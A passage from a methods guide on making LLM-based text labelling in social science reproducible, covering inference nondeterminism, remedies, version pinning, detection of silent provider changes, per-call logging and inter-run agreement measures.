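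Single questions are closer to a labelling task. On 200 school mathematics problems, caching changed 3.5 percent of the replies of a 16-bit model. It changed between 41.5 and 48 percent of the replies of quantized versions, which store the parameters in fewer bits to fit on a cheaper GPU. Researchers who run models on their own computers often use such versions. The changes did not make the answers noticeably worse. In 1,300 comparisons, caching corrected 13 answers and made 7 wrong.

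These measurements help estimate which speeches' labels are at risk. Caching typically changed the gap between the two leading scores by about 0.03 in the 16-bit model and 0.16 in a four-bit version. The earlier speech with scores of 2.0 for "civil" and 1.6 for "uncivil" has a gap of 0.4, so its label is fairly safe at 16 bits and temperature 0. A speech with probabilities of 51 and 49 percent has a gap of only 0.04, so its label could easily flip. The first speech's label is less safe at four bits, where 20 of 246 token choices with a gap between 0.3 and 1 flipped.

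### Hardware and expert sub-networks

Different GPUs may use different kernels, and a model spread over four GPUs combines its partial sums differently from one spread over two. Batch-invariant kernels eliminate variation within one device, but their results still depend on the type of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Two researchers who run the same model file on different GPUs may therefore get different labels, even if each can reproduce their own results exactly.

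Many large models have a further source of variation because they divide part of their computation among sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. *Variational Routing* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a router scores every expert, selects the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by probability. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can swap one for the other. The token then passes through different parameters, which can change the model's next-token scores much more than the rounding difference alone would.

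Other users' requests can also affect routing in ways unrelated to rounding. An expert may accept only a limited number of tokens per batch, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists dropping the excess tokens as a common shortcut in production systems. Whether an expert processes a token from a speech that a researcher submits may then depend on what other people have sent. Batch-invariant kernels cannot correct this, because the calculation is different. But expert routing does not have to cause variation, since Qwen3-235B uses it and gave 1,000 identical replies with batch-invariant kernels.

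### Background temperature

Users of a commercial API cannot observe any of these causes, so a single measure of their combined effect is useful. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes a service's background temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfectly stable model would vary as much as the service does when its temperature is set to 0.

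To estimate it for GPT-4.1-nano, they asked the model 200 questions 100 times each at temperature 0, with replies of up to 32 tokens. For each question, they computed the share of replies that were identical to the most common one. They then ran a small open-weight model on their own machine at many temperatures to find the one that gave the most similar shares. The best match was 0.05 for this model and 0.10 for a second local model, so they report the average, 0.075. For three other services, they used only 30 questions.

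| Service tested | Background temperature (average) | Estimates from the two local models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.075 | 0.05 and 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.065 | 0.05 and 0.08 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.015 | 0.01 and 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 with both |

Taken literally, a background temperature of 0.075 means that the model would label the speech with scores of 2.0 and 1.6 "uncivil" in about one run out of 200. It would label a speech with a 51 percent probability of "civil" as "uncivil" in 37 percent of runs. These figures are rough. The estimate for GPT-4.1-nano doubles with the choice of reference model, and a value of 0 means only that no reply differed in 30 short tests on one service. All four models are also old. The method is more useful than the numbers because a researcher can apply it to whatever service she uses.

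### Remedies and their costs

People who run their own server have several remedies. In the table, SGLang is another open-source serving program, and latency is the time the server takes per output token.

| Remedy | What it requires | Measured cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, caching off | Control of the server | 0.87 seconds per request, against 0.29 with caching | *Same Request, Different Answer* |
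| Batch-invariant kernels | Replacing the standard kernels | 42 to 55 seconds for 1,000 short replies, against 26 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | A setting on the server | 1.6 to 6.3 times the normal latency | Xin and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | A setting on the server | 2.8 to 10.3 times the normal latency | Xin and colleagues |
| FP32 throughout | Twice the memory | About twice the time | Yuan and colleagues |
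| LLM-42 | A modified version of SGLang | 911 tokens per second, against 931, if one request in 11 needs it | Gond and colleagues |

For a study of 1,000 speeches, the simplest remedy is the first, processing requests one at a time. At 0.87 seconds per request, this would take about 15 minutes. Companies cannot work this way because it would waste most of a server's capacity, but a researcher with her own GPU often can. The output is reproducible only on the same machine with the same software.

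Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. They are slower because they don't use the techniques that keep all the cores busy. Estimates of the lost speed vary widely. Horace He put it at about 20 percent for matrix multiplication, while Gond and colleagues measured 63 percent for one such operation on their GPU.

The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang build on these kernels, and a researcher only has to switch them on. The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the workload. Xin and colleagues got the high figures in the table with larger models on four GPUs. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced tokens per second by 24 to 36 percent in bulk processing with an eight-billion-parameter model.

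These modes do not always keep a model's scores identical. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether the scores stayed identical to the last bit when they changed the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, or the use of the cache. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test, and so did SGLang's with one of two attention kernels. With the other kernel, SGLang's scores matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text the model had generated step by step and the same text processed as a prompt. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed in every category of test. A mismatch in the last bit may not change any token, but a researcher should not assume that the mode works for her model.

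New research systems are reducing the slowdown that comes with making output reproducible. Detent, from Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels but fixes the choice among them, and its latency was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that pads batches to fixed sizes and processes 15 to 324 percent more tokens per second than batch-invariant methods.

Higher precision, such as FP32, makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change which token the model chooses, although it does not fix the order of addition. With FP32, Yuan and colleagues found that only 2.2 percent of one model's MATH500 replies differed across the 12 set-ups. Because those set-ups included two types of GPU, FP32 can also help a colleague reproduce results on different hardware. However, a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes in FP32, compared with 14 in a 16-bit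 format. Yuan and colleagues also propose LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of replies differed.

LLM-42 lets the server generate text quickly and checks it afterwards. The server produces a group of tokens, such as 64, in ordinary batches. It then recomputes them in a check that always handles the same number of tokens, so the order of addition is the same each time. If the tokens match, the server releases them. Otherwise it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check, and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, so that hidden differences cannot affect later tokens.

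The main advantage of LLM-42 is that it adds extra work only for requests that need identical output. When Gond and colleagues switched on SGLang's deterministic mode for one request among 11, the whole server slowed from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Even when every request needed identical output, LLM-42 was faster than that mode in seven of eight workloads and 6 percent slower in the other. In the worst case, it recomputed 11 percent of the tokens. The tests used only one model, and LLM-42 does not give identical results across different types of GPU.

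Researchers who use a commercial API cannot apply any of these remedies, because they all change the kernels, number format, batches or cache, which only the company can access. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken* that even setting a seed usually cannot remove such effects in a managed service. A company could offer LLM-42's check for individual requests, since LLM-42 already has a switch for this. Meanwhile, API users can ask for a one-word label without written reasoning, if this does not make the labels less accurate.

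### Testing one's own set-up

The political scientist can find out in an afternoon whether her own server has this problem. She takes 50 speeches, including some that her expert coders found difficult, and adds a few prompts that call for long replies. She sets the temperature to 0, saves the full text and the token probabilities, and restarts the server before each of four passes:

1. One request at a time, with caching off.
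2. The same again.
3. One request at a time, with caching on.
4. All requests at once, mixed with unrelated prompts, with caching off.

If the first two passes differ, something she has not yet controlled is affecting the output, such as another program using the same server. If the first and third passes differ, the cause is caching, and if the first and fourth differ, the cause is batching. She should compare the probabilities as well as the labels, because the arithmetic can vary without changing the label, as when a probability shifts from 58 to 53 percent.

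She also needs to check that the cache settings take effect. In the experiments for *Same Request, Different Answer*, vLLM's replies contained no count of reused tokens, and only the server's log showed that the cache was working. A llama.cpp command for erasing the cache returned a success message but left the contents in place.

With an API, she can only measure the total variation. She sends each prompt at least 50 times, the minimum that Messina and Scotta suggest, and spreads the requests over several days, at both busy and quiet hours. For each prompt, she records the share of replies that match the most common one. The random draw affects this figure if the model does not accept a temperature of 0, and a silent model update during the test would affect it too. The long prompts matter here too, because a test that stopped after 100 tokens would have found no variation in He's experiment.

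## Fixing the model version and recording every call

Fixed settings and stable arithmetic help only while the model stays the same. A company can change a model on its server at any time, and it may shut the model down within a year or two. A researcher can't prevent this, but she can request a pinned version, check it for changes while she works, and save enough of each call to continue the analysis without the model.

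### Names, versions and shutdown dates

The model name in a script does not always identify a single model. OpenAI accepts both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". The dated name is a pinned version and should always refer to the same model, while the company can redirect the undated name to a newer one. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that names containing "latest" are also redirected without notice. OpenAI's API reference lists dated names for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 but only undated ones for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, so researchers cannot pin a version of those models.

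Pinning protects a study against silent replacement but not against retirement, because OpenAI shuts down dated versions too.

| Model | Latest dated version | Announced shutdown | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 33 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 30 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
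| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

Not every model is retired this quickly. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, has no shutdown date in the same list. But sixteen months is short compared with the time it takes to write and peer-review a social science article, so a model may be shut down before the article appears. This has already happened to some of the experiments on randomness. Messina and Scotta estimated the background temperature of GPT-4.1-nano, which OpenAI also scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

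### Detecting an unannounced change

A provider can also change how it serves a model without changing the model's name. It might move the model to different hardware, store the parameters in fewer bits to save money, or add hidden instructions to every prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes.

They send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little from call to call because of the server's arithmetic, so a single request proves nothing, but averages over repeated requests are much steadier. With $\bar a_i$ for the average log probability of token $i$ in one batch of requests and $\bar b_i$ for its average in a later batch, they compute the mean difference over all $n$ tokens:

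$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

Suppose there are two tokens, and the average for one goes from −0.5 to −0.9 and for the other from −1.2 to −1.0. Then $S$ is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. To judge whether this is more than noise, the researcher pools the replies from both batches, splits them at random into two new groups and computes $S$ again, repeating this many times. If hardly any random split gives an $S$ as large as 0.3, then the model, or something around it, has changed.

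Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of extra training. The probability that a changed model got a higher $S$ than an unchanged one was 0.915. A rival method, which asks 100 multiple-choice questions and compares the scores, reached 0.878. The confidence intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of the single-letter method is its price. At GPT-4.1's rates, a year of hourly monitoring costs $0.14 with that method and $332 with the multiple-choice questions.

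They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single company, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. About 150 of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve such models, so most of the changes would have occurred there even if all endpoints changed equally often. But these companies' endpoints also changed more often. Each averaged about one suspected change per year of observation, compared with about one every four years for those of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure.

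Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks AI and xAI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases therefore remain unconfirmed. The true number could be higher, because the researchers flagged only large shifts to avoid false alarms.

The method cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of graphics processor, and it misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a tendency to stop sooner. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned.

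The political scientist can use it to check for model changes during her own study. She sends "x" 24 times before she labels the first speech, again on each day of the work, and once more after the last speech. If $S$ jumps, she relabels some of the early speeches to see whether the labels have changed. If her model returns no log probabilities, she can use the rival method of repeated questions, and speeches with gold labels would make good questions. That method is expensive only when run every hour, and a single comparison costs about 75 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

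OpenAI has a simpler signal, the system fingerprint, which is a short code in the API's reply that identifies the configuration of the server software. A new code means the configuration has changed. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, point out that the code changes often and that nobody can go back to an old one. Researchers can therefore use it to explain why two runs differ, but not to repeat the first run. OpenAI has now deprecated the field, so researchers should save the code when it appears but not rely on it being there.

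### Repeated labelling over several months

In *Replication for Language Models*, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) measured how much labels change over time by giving the same labelling tasks to language models and crowd workers in repeated rounds over several months. The models' results varied more from round to round than the crowd workers' did, enough to affect regression estimates and their statistical significance. The exception was Llama, an open-weight model installed on the researchers' own machine, which varied less than the crowd workers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe the experiment in detail.

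Barrie, Palmer and Spirling concluded that results from proprietary models are neither replicable nor robust. Nobody can regenerate the output exactly, and the company can update or withdraw the model that a finding depends on. They consider crowd coding robust because the averaged labels of different crowds come close to expert judgement, although it isn't exactly replicable, since a researcher can't hire the same workers twice.

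Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but object to the comparison. The figures for language models include variation across several models, while the figures for people come from a single pool of crowd workers, which will naturally vary less. A fair test would compare several models with several pools, for instance by hiring three new research assistants every month. Nobody knows how stable the human labels would be in such a test.

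The objection weakens the claim that people are more consistent coders than models. It matters less for the finding about hosted models, because the choice of human coders can't explain why a local Llama was more consistent than models behind an API. The design can't show how much of the hosted models' variation came from new versions, since labels collected over several months also contain ordinary noise between runs.

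### Keeping a copy of an open-weight model

Nobody can update or retire a model file that a researcher has downloaded. Both teams recommend open-weight models for this reason, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make them the default for research.

To prove later which file she used, the researcher computes its hash, a short string that a standard program derives from the file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file will almost certainly change the hash. Baltes and colleagues give the example "llama3.3, tag 70b-instruct-q8_0, checksum d5b5e1b84868" for Ollama, a program that downloads and runs open-weight models. The tag identifies the model's size and quantization, and the checksum is a shortened hash. A colleague with suitable hardware can then start the same model with one command, if Ollama still offers it.

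Because of that condition, a copy in a permanent archive is safer than a link. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face may change or disappear, and want archived materials to carry a DOI or a similar lasting identifier. A model with 31 billion parameters takes up about 62 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which may exceed an archive's limits. In that case the researcher can keep her own copy and publish its hash.

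Running the model also costs a little money. Renting a suitable graphics processor costs $0.50 to $1.50 per hour, according to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, and a university's own machine may cost the researcher nothing. They find that models with 20 to 40 billion parameters often do well for the price. Models with 70 billion or more are expensive to run locally and often do no better on the tasks studied.

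The more serious drawback of an open-weight model is that a commercial one may be more accurate for the task. In one of Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's three tests, on articles about political threats, labels from GPT-5.5 gave nearly the same regression result as the human labels, while labels from the open-weight models Llama and Mistral overstated the effect. A stable model is of little use if it gets the coefficient wrong, so the researcher needs to compare the candidates on her gold labels before she commits to one.

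The political scientist can also use both kinds of model. Baltes and colleagues recommend running an open model as a baseline next to any commercial one. If both give a similar party coefficient, later readers will still have one version of the study they can rerun.

Paying a company to host an open-weight model does not bring the same protection, as Chauvin and colleagues' 34 suspected changes suggest.

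### What to save for each call

Incomplete records can make replication impossible even while the model still exists. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 85 software-engineering papers from 2024 that centred on language models. Eighteen of them used OpenAI's models and provided replication materials. Only five of those had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

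| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model | The name in the request and the name in the reply |
| Fingerprint or hash | The provider's code, or the hash of the model file |
| Prompt | The complete text as sent, with definitions, examples and the speech |
| Settings | For each one, the value requested, the value applied, and the evidence for it |
| Seed | The value for this particular call |
| Time | Date, time and time zone |
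| Provider and route | The company that ran the model, and any intermediary |
| Software | Versions of the script, the packages and any serving program |
| Hardware and quantization | Type and number of processors, bits per parameter, or "not disclosed" |
| Raw output | The whole reply, the token probabilities, and the reason the model stopped |
| Parsing rule | The exact rule that turns the reply into a label |
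| Failed calls | Every attempt, with its time and error message |

The requested and returned model names both matter because a provider may redirect a request to another model. When Google sends requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, a log that contains only the requested name would list the wrong model for every label.

The parsing rule is part of the measurement. Suppose the political scientist's script looks for the word "civil" in each reply and otherwise assigns "uncivil". Since "uncivil" contains "civil", the script will label every speech civil. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) shows how much such rules can matter in research on companies' financial disclosures. It kept the model's stored responses fixed and changed only the rules for turning them into data. In one configuration, counting more document sections and more labels raised the measured rate of current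 or past shocks from 34 to 89 percent. The broader counting also reversed the sign of a regression coefficient in all four configurations, though the change in the coefficient was statistically detectable in only two.

Failed calls belong in the log because they are rarely random. A model may refuse to judge the most abusive speeches, and a script that treats an unreadable reply as "civil" would then mislabel those speeches. *From Prompt to Variable* recommends treating failed extractions as missing data. Retries also need a rule. Resending a request does no harm if the server was busy and returned nothing. But if the script repeats a request until it gets a valid label, it may replace a refusal with whatever label the model happens to produce on a later attempt. The log should show how often this happened and for which party's speeches.

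A length limit can also cut off more replies to one type of prompt than to another. In a trial for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), on automated reports about disasters, a limit of 32,000 tokens cut off 25 percent of the replies to one type of prompt and 8 percent of the replies to another. The researchers raised the limit to 48,000, and then only 1 percent of replies were incomplete. In the invented study, longer speeches might lead to longer written reasoning, so a low limit would lose more speeches from the party with longer speeches. The API's reply includes the reason the model stopped, and saving that field is enough to detect the problem.

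### A complete record for one speech

The record below is for one speech in the invented study, and its values are illustrative. The political scientist uses GPT-4.1 because it still lets her set the temperature. Her script writes each record as one line of a JSONL text file, but the record is split over several lines here to make it easier to read.

```json
{
  "speech_id": "speech_0417",
  "run": 3,
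  "attempt": 2,
  "time_sent": "2026-12-02T14:07:31Z",
  "provider": "OpenAI",
  "route": "direct, no intermediary",
  "model_requested": "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14",
  "model_returned": "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14",
  "system_fingerprint": "fp_3a91c07e52",
  "weights_hash": "not available",
  "hardware": "not disclosed",
  "quantization": "not disclosed",
  "software": "label_speeches.py v1.4; Python 3.13; openai 2.9",
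  "prompt": "A speech is uncivil if it insults or demeans a person or group. Reply with one word, civil or uncivil. Speech: The minister has the memory of a goldfish and half its charm.",
  "settings": {
    "temperature": {"requested": 0, "applied": 0,
                    "evidence": "no error; tested 2026-12-01"},
    "top_p": {"requested": 1, "applied": 1, "evidence": "no error"},
    "seed": {"requested": 417003, "applied": "unknown",
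             "evidence": "best effort; no effect at temperature 0"},
    "max_completion_tokens": {"requested": 20, "applied": 20,
                              "evidence": "no error"},
    "service_tier": {"requested": "default", "applied": "default",
                     "evidence": "stated in reply"}
  },
  "response_id": "chatcmpl-x7Qe41",
  "finish_reason": "stop",
  "tokens": {"prompt": 49, "cached": 0, "output": 3},
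  "raw_output": "Uncivil.",
  "first_token_logprobs": {"Unc": -0.22, "Civil": -1.62},
  "parsing_rule": "v2: lower case; strip spaces and full stops; accept only 'civil' or 'uncivil'; anything else is missing",
  "label": "uncivil",
  "earlier_attempts": [
    {"time_sent": "2026-12-02T14:07:09Z", "error": "429 rate limit"}
  ]
}
```

The first attempt failed because the script sent requests too quickly, and the second succeeded. The log probabilities are for the first token of the reply, "Unc", which is the start of "Uncivil". They correspond to 80 percent for "uncivil" and 20 percent for "civil", so the two labels were not especially close. The count of cached tokens shows whether caching could have affected the reply.

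When a researcher runs an open-weight model on her own machine, she records the hash of the model file instead of the fingerprint, and she can also fill in the hardware and quantization. The software entry should then include the serving program, its version, and its caching and batching settings.

Saving the full prompt for every call takes up little space. For 20 runs over 1,000 speeches of about 1,000 words each, the file would hold 20,000 prompts and come to roughly 120 megabytes.

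### When the model ignores a setting

The model can use a different value for a setting than the one the script sends, and the reply usually doesn't show this. OpenAI's replies include the model name and the type of processing used, but not the temperature. Each setting in the record therefore has a third entry for evidence, which can be a field in the reply, the provider's documentation, or a comparison of replies at the lowest and highest temperatures.

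OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes several ways the value set in a request can differ from the value used. For this model, OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. It also accepts a limit on the length of the model's reasoning but ignores it. OpenRouter changes the effort level "minimal" to "low", and changes "xhigh" to "high" if a model lacks "xhigh". If a request sets effort in two places, one overrides the other.

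| What happens to the setting | What to write in the record |
|---|---|
| The API accepts it | Requested 0, applied 0, and the test or document that supports this |
| The API refuses it | Requested 0, refused, with the error message; then a second record for the request without it |
| An intermediary drops it | Requested 0, not applied; the document that says so and the date of reading |
| An intermediary replaces it | Requested "xhigh", applied "high", and the same evidence |
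| The script does not send it | Unsent; the provider's default, with its value if known |

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* uses the last kind of entry, listing one group of settings as "default / unsent". This is more accurate than copying a number from the documentation, because the default may change later. If OpenRouter dropped the temperature, the political scientist should write in her methods section that she asked for 0 and that the setting had no effect.

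### What the reporting standards ask for

Each record describes one call, and the article has to condense thousands of them into a paragraph or a table. Several groups have proposed standards for this. Coqueret and colleagues, writing for economists in July 2026, propose one that covers both the article and the replication package, the bundle of data and code that many journals require. They also offer guidance for the data editors who check these packages. Editors need this guidance because they can't expect to get the published numbers when they rerun a labelling script through a commercial API, so they need another way to decide whether the package is in order.

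Timoneda and Vallejo Vera write for political scientists and give a single list of items to disclose. Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 software-engineering researchers, divide their guidelines into requirements ("must") and recommendations ("should").

| Item | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | Baltes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Yes | Must, in the paper itself |
| Settings the researcher chose | Yes | Must, in the paper itself |
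| Settings left at their defaults | Not listed separately | Should |
| Fingerprint or checksum | Repository identifier only | Should |
| Quantization | Yes, as a change to the model | Should, with level and method |
| Prompts | Final prompt in full, and a summary of the variants tried | Must publish all prompts |
| Hardware | Type, number and memory of processors | Should describe how they hosted or accessed the model |

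The two lists agree on the essentials and differ in ways that reflect their fields. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also ask for the number of repeated runs and the codebook that human coders used. Researchers seldom copy the codebook into the prompt word for word, so they want the two shown together to let readers see what changed. Baltes and colleagues are stricter about technical identifiers. They also advise reviewers to request a minor revision when version details are missing, and not to reject the paper unless the gap hides a deeper problem.

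Parsing gets less attention. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cover it only indirectly, by asking for the required output format and the code. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration research, explicitly asks researchers to report how they parsed and cleaned the output, because otherwise readers can't tell how often the model failed to follow its instructions.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's list is the best starting point for the study of the speeches because it was designed for labels used in a regression. The political scientist would add the parsing rule, the number of failed calls, and the defaults and checksums from Baltes and colleagues.

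### Software that keeps the log

Nobody needs to write these records by hand. Two packages for R, a programming language popular in statistics, produce much of the log automatically.

LLMR sends requests to commercial and hosted models. According to LLMR's *Reproducibility and cost*, one command at the start of a session turns on a JSONL log. Every later call adds a record with the full request, the reply, the token counts, the timing, the request ID and the model version that the server reports. The log never contains the researcher's API keys. For confidential material, she can set it to omit the text and keep only the settings and counts. Another command drafts a methods paragraph from the recorded results and marks as unknown anything it can't establish.

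The package localLLM runs open-weight models on the researcher's own computer. According to localLLM's *Reproducible Output*, the package computes two hashes for every call, one from the model's name, the prompt and the settings, and one from the reply. Two colleagues can compare these short strings to check that they sent the same input and got the same output. Commands run before and after the analysis create a log of the time, the platform, the R and package versions, the model file and the settings, plus one hash for the whole session. Another command reports the operating system, processor and memory.

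Neither log is quite complete. LLMR saves the settings in the request, but a server or an intermediary may have ignored them. It records only the version that the server reports, and its developers warn that providers update the software behind fixed model names. In localLLM, the input hash covers the model's name but not the contents of the model file, so the researcher should hash that file herself. She also has to add her parsing rule to the log with either package.

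### Repeating the analysis after the model is gone

A study of this kind has two stages. First, the model reads the speeches and writes its replies. Then ordinary code turns the replies into labels and the labels into a party coefficient. If the political scientist archives the raw replies, anybody can repeat the second stage years later and get exactly the same coefficient, because that stage doesn't use a language model and any random step in it can use a fixed seed.

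*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models propose research ideas, archived every raw API reply, and its analysis scripts read only those files. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, treats its stored measurements as the reference for the numbers in the paper, because hosted models change. Its protocol and code are the reference for anyone who wants to repeat the study on newer models.

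Economists have long handled other data this way. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* compares commercial language models with the licensed software and online services that researchers already use without being able to inspect how they work. A researcher who downloads data through an API gets a fixed set of outputs that an archive can preserve even if the service later closes. A file of model replies can be preserved in the same way.

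Raw replies are much more useful than the final labels alone, which only let a colleague rerun the regression. With the replies, the colleague can also try another parsing rule, count the refusals for each party, or use the token probabilities to find speeches where two labels were almost equally likely. He can have a new model label the same speeches and see where its labels differ from the old ones. If someone later collects more gold labels, he can check the old model's accuracy without access to it.

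He can't find out how the retired model would have responded to a different definition of incivility, or how it would label next year's speeches. Researchers have to test the prompt's wording while the model still exists, and those results belong in the archive too. He also can't be sure that the file contains every run. A researcher could label the speeches five times, keep only the most convenient set, and still have an archive that reproduces her coefficient perfectly. A log that numbers all runs and attempts from the start makes such a choice easier to notice, though a dishonest researcher could still delete entries.

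Parliamentary speeches are public, so the political scientist can publish everything. Someone who works with private interviews or licensed texts may have to publish less. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* logged hashes, call times and model names, but no text. A colleague with lawful access to the same texts can use such hashes to confirm that his copies match, but he needs the replies themselves to repeat the parsing. A researcher who cannot publish the replies can deposit them in a restricted-access archive and publish the labels and hashes openly.

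## Repeating the same prompt: how many runs, and how to pool them

With the model and settings fixed and every call on record, the political scientist can measure the remaining variation by running the same task several times. She can also pool the runs into one label per speech. Pooling makes labels more stable, but it helps least on the speeches that need it most. The procedure has five steps:

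1. Run the task about ten times on a random sample of the texts, as a pilot.
2. Count, for each text, how often the runs disagree.
3. Use these counts to choose the number of runs for the full study.
4. Write down the pooling rule before labelling the full set.
5. Report how much the runs differed, together with the pooled result.

A pilot of 200 speeches with ten runs each takes 2,000 calls. It should use the settings planned for the full study, because settings can change both the answers and their spread. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had GPT-5 compare two business plans 120 times at low reasoning effort and 120 times at high effort. The average score rose from 54.6 at low effort to 65.0 at high effort, and the spread also increased.

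### Measuring agreement between runs

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of texts that get the same label in two runs. If two runs differ on 48 of the 1,000 speeches, exact agreement is 95.2 percent. With more than two runs, the researcher compares every pair of runs and takes the average. For one speech that $k$ of $S$ runs label "uncivil", the share of pairs that agree is

$$A=\frac{k(k-1)+(S-k)(S-k-1)}{S(S-1)}$$

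If two of five runs say "uncivil" and three say "civil", four of the ten pairs agree, so $A$ is 40 percent. A stricter measure counts only the texts that get the same label in every run. This measure can fall but never rise as runs are added, so it means little unless the researcher also reports the number of runs.

Exact agreement can look impressive when one label is rare. If only 1 percent of speeches are uncivil, two coders who each pick 1 percent of the speeches at random will agree on about 98 percent of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

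$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels for the same text that differ. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is how often two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

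Suppose the two runs that differ on 48 speeches each label 200 speeches "uncivil". Of the 2,000 labels, 400 are "uncivil" and 1,600 are "civil", so two labels drawn at random differ 32 percent of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.048/0.320 = 0.85. If each run had labelled only 50 speeches "uncivil", two labels drawn at random would differ 9.5 percent of the time, and the same 48 differences would give an alpha of 0.49.

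The same effect appears with human coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves, without discussing difficult cases. Few of the texts concerned commercial issues, and pairs of coders agreed 90 percent of the time on whether a text did, but alpha was only 0.37. They agreed 72 percent of the time on gun control, where alpha was slightly higher at 0.41. When a label is rare and there are only 100 texts, changing how one text is coded can change alpha a great deal. It is therefore best to report both percent agreement and alpha, along with how common each label is.

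*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) follows a common convention that treats an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable and one from 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative. That study compared models with human coders. Repeated runs of one model should meet a higher standard, because they share the same parameters and systematic errors of interpretation.

Fang and colleagues provide code for computing alpha in Python and R. Their example compares numerical scores, so it sets the level of measurement to "interval". For labels such as "civil" and "uncivil", that setting should be "nominal".

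### How a stable average can hide changing labels

A researcher who compares only the totals of two runs may miss most of the changes. Suppose two parties gave 500 speeches each, and both runs label 200 of the 1,000 speeches "uncivil", a rate of 20 percent. Between the runs, 24 speeches changed from "civil" to "uncivil" and another 24 changed the other way. If the first 24 all belong to one party and the other 24 to its rival, the gap between the parties changes by 9.6 percentage points. Random noise is very unlikely to produce such a complete split, but the researcher can't rule it out from the totals alone.

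Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers in the same way. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked open-weight models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 1.0, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B averaged 61.6 percent correct on a set of general-knowledge questions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between runs, but it answered only half of the questions consistently.

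On that test, the nine small models answered an average of 69 percent of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, 46 percent at 0.7 and 32 percent at 1.0. Three larger models, with roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters, answered 96 to 99 percent consistently at 0.3 and 87 to 98 percent at 1.0. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that larger models may have seen more of the test questions in training, which could make them look more consistent than they would be on new questions.

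Consistent answers were often wrong. Llama 3.3 70B answered 98 percent of the questions consistently at the lowest temperature, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. For a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 74 and 55 percent.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that a few changed labels can move a regression coefficient if they belong to influential observations. They therefore advise researchers to compute the coefficient separately for each run rather than assume that a steady accuracy score means a stable coefficient.

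### The arithmetic of a majority vote

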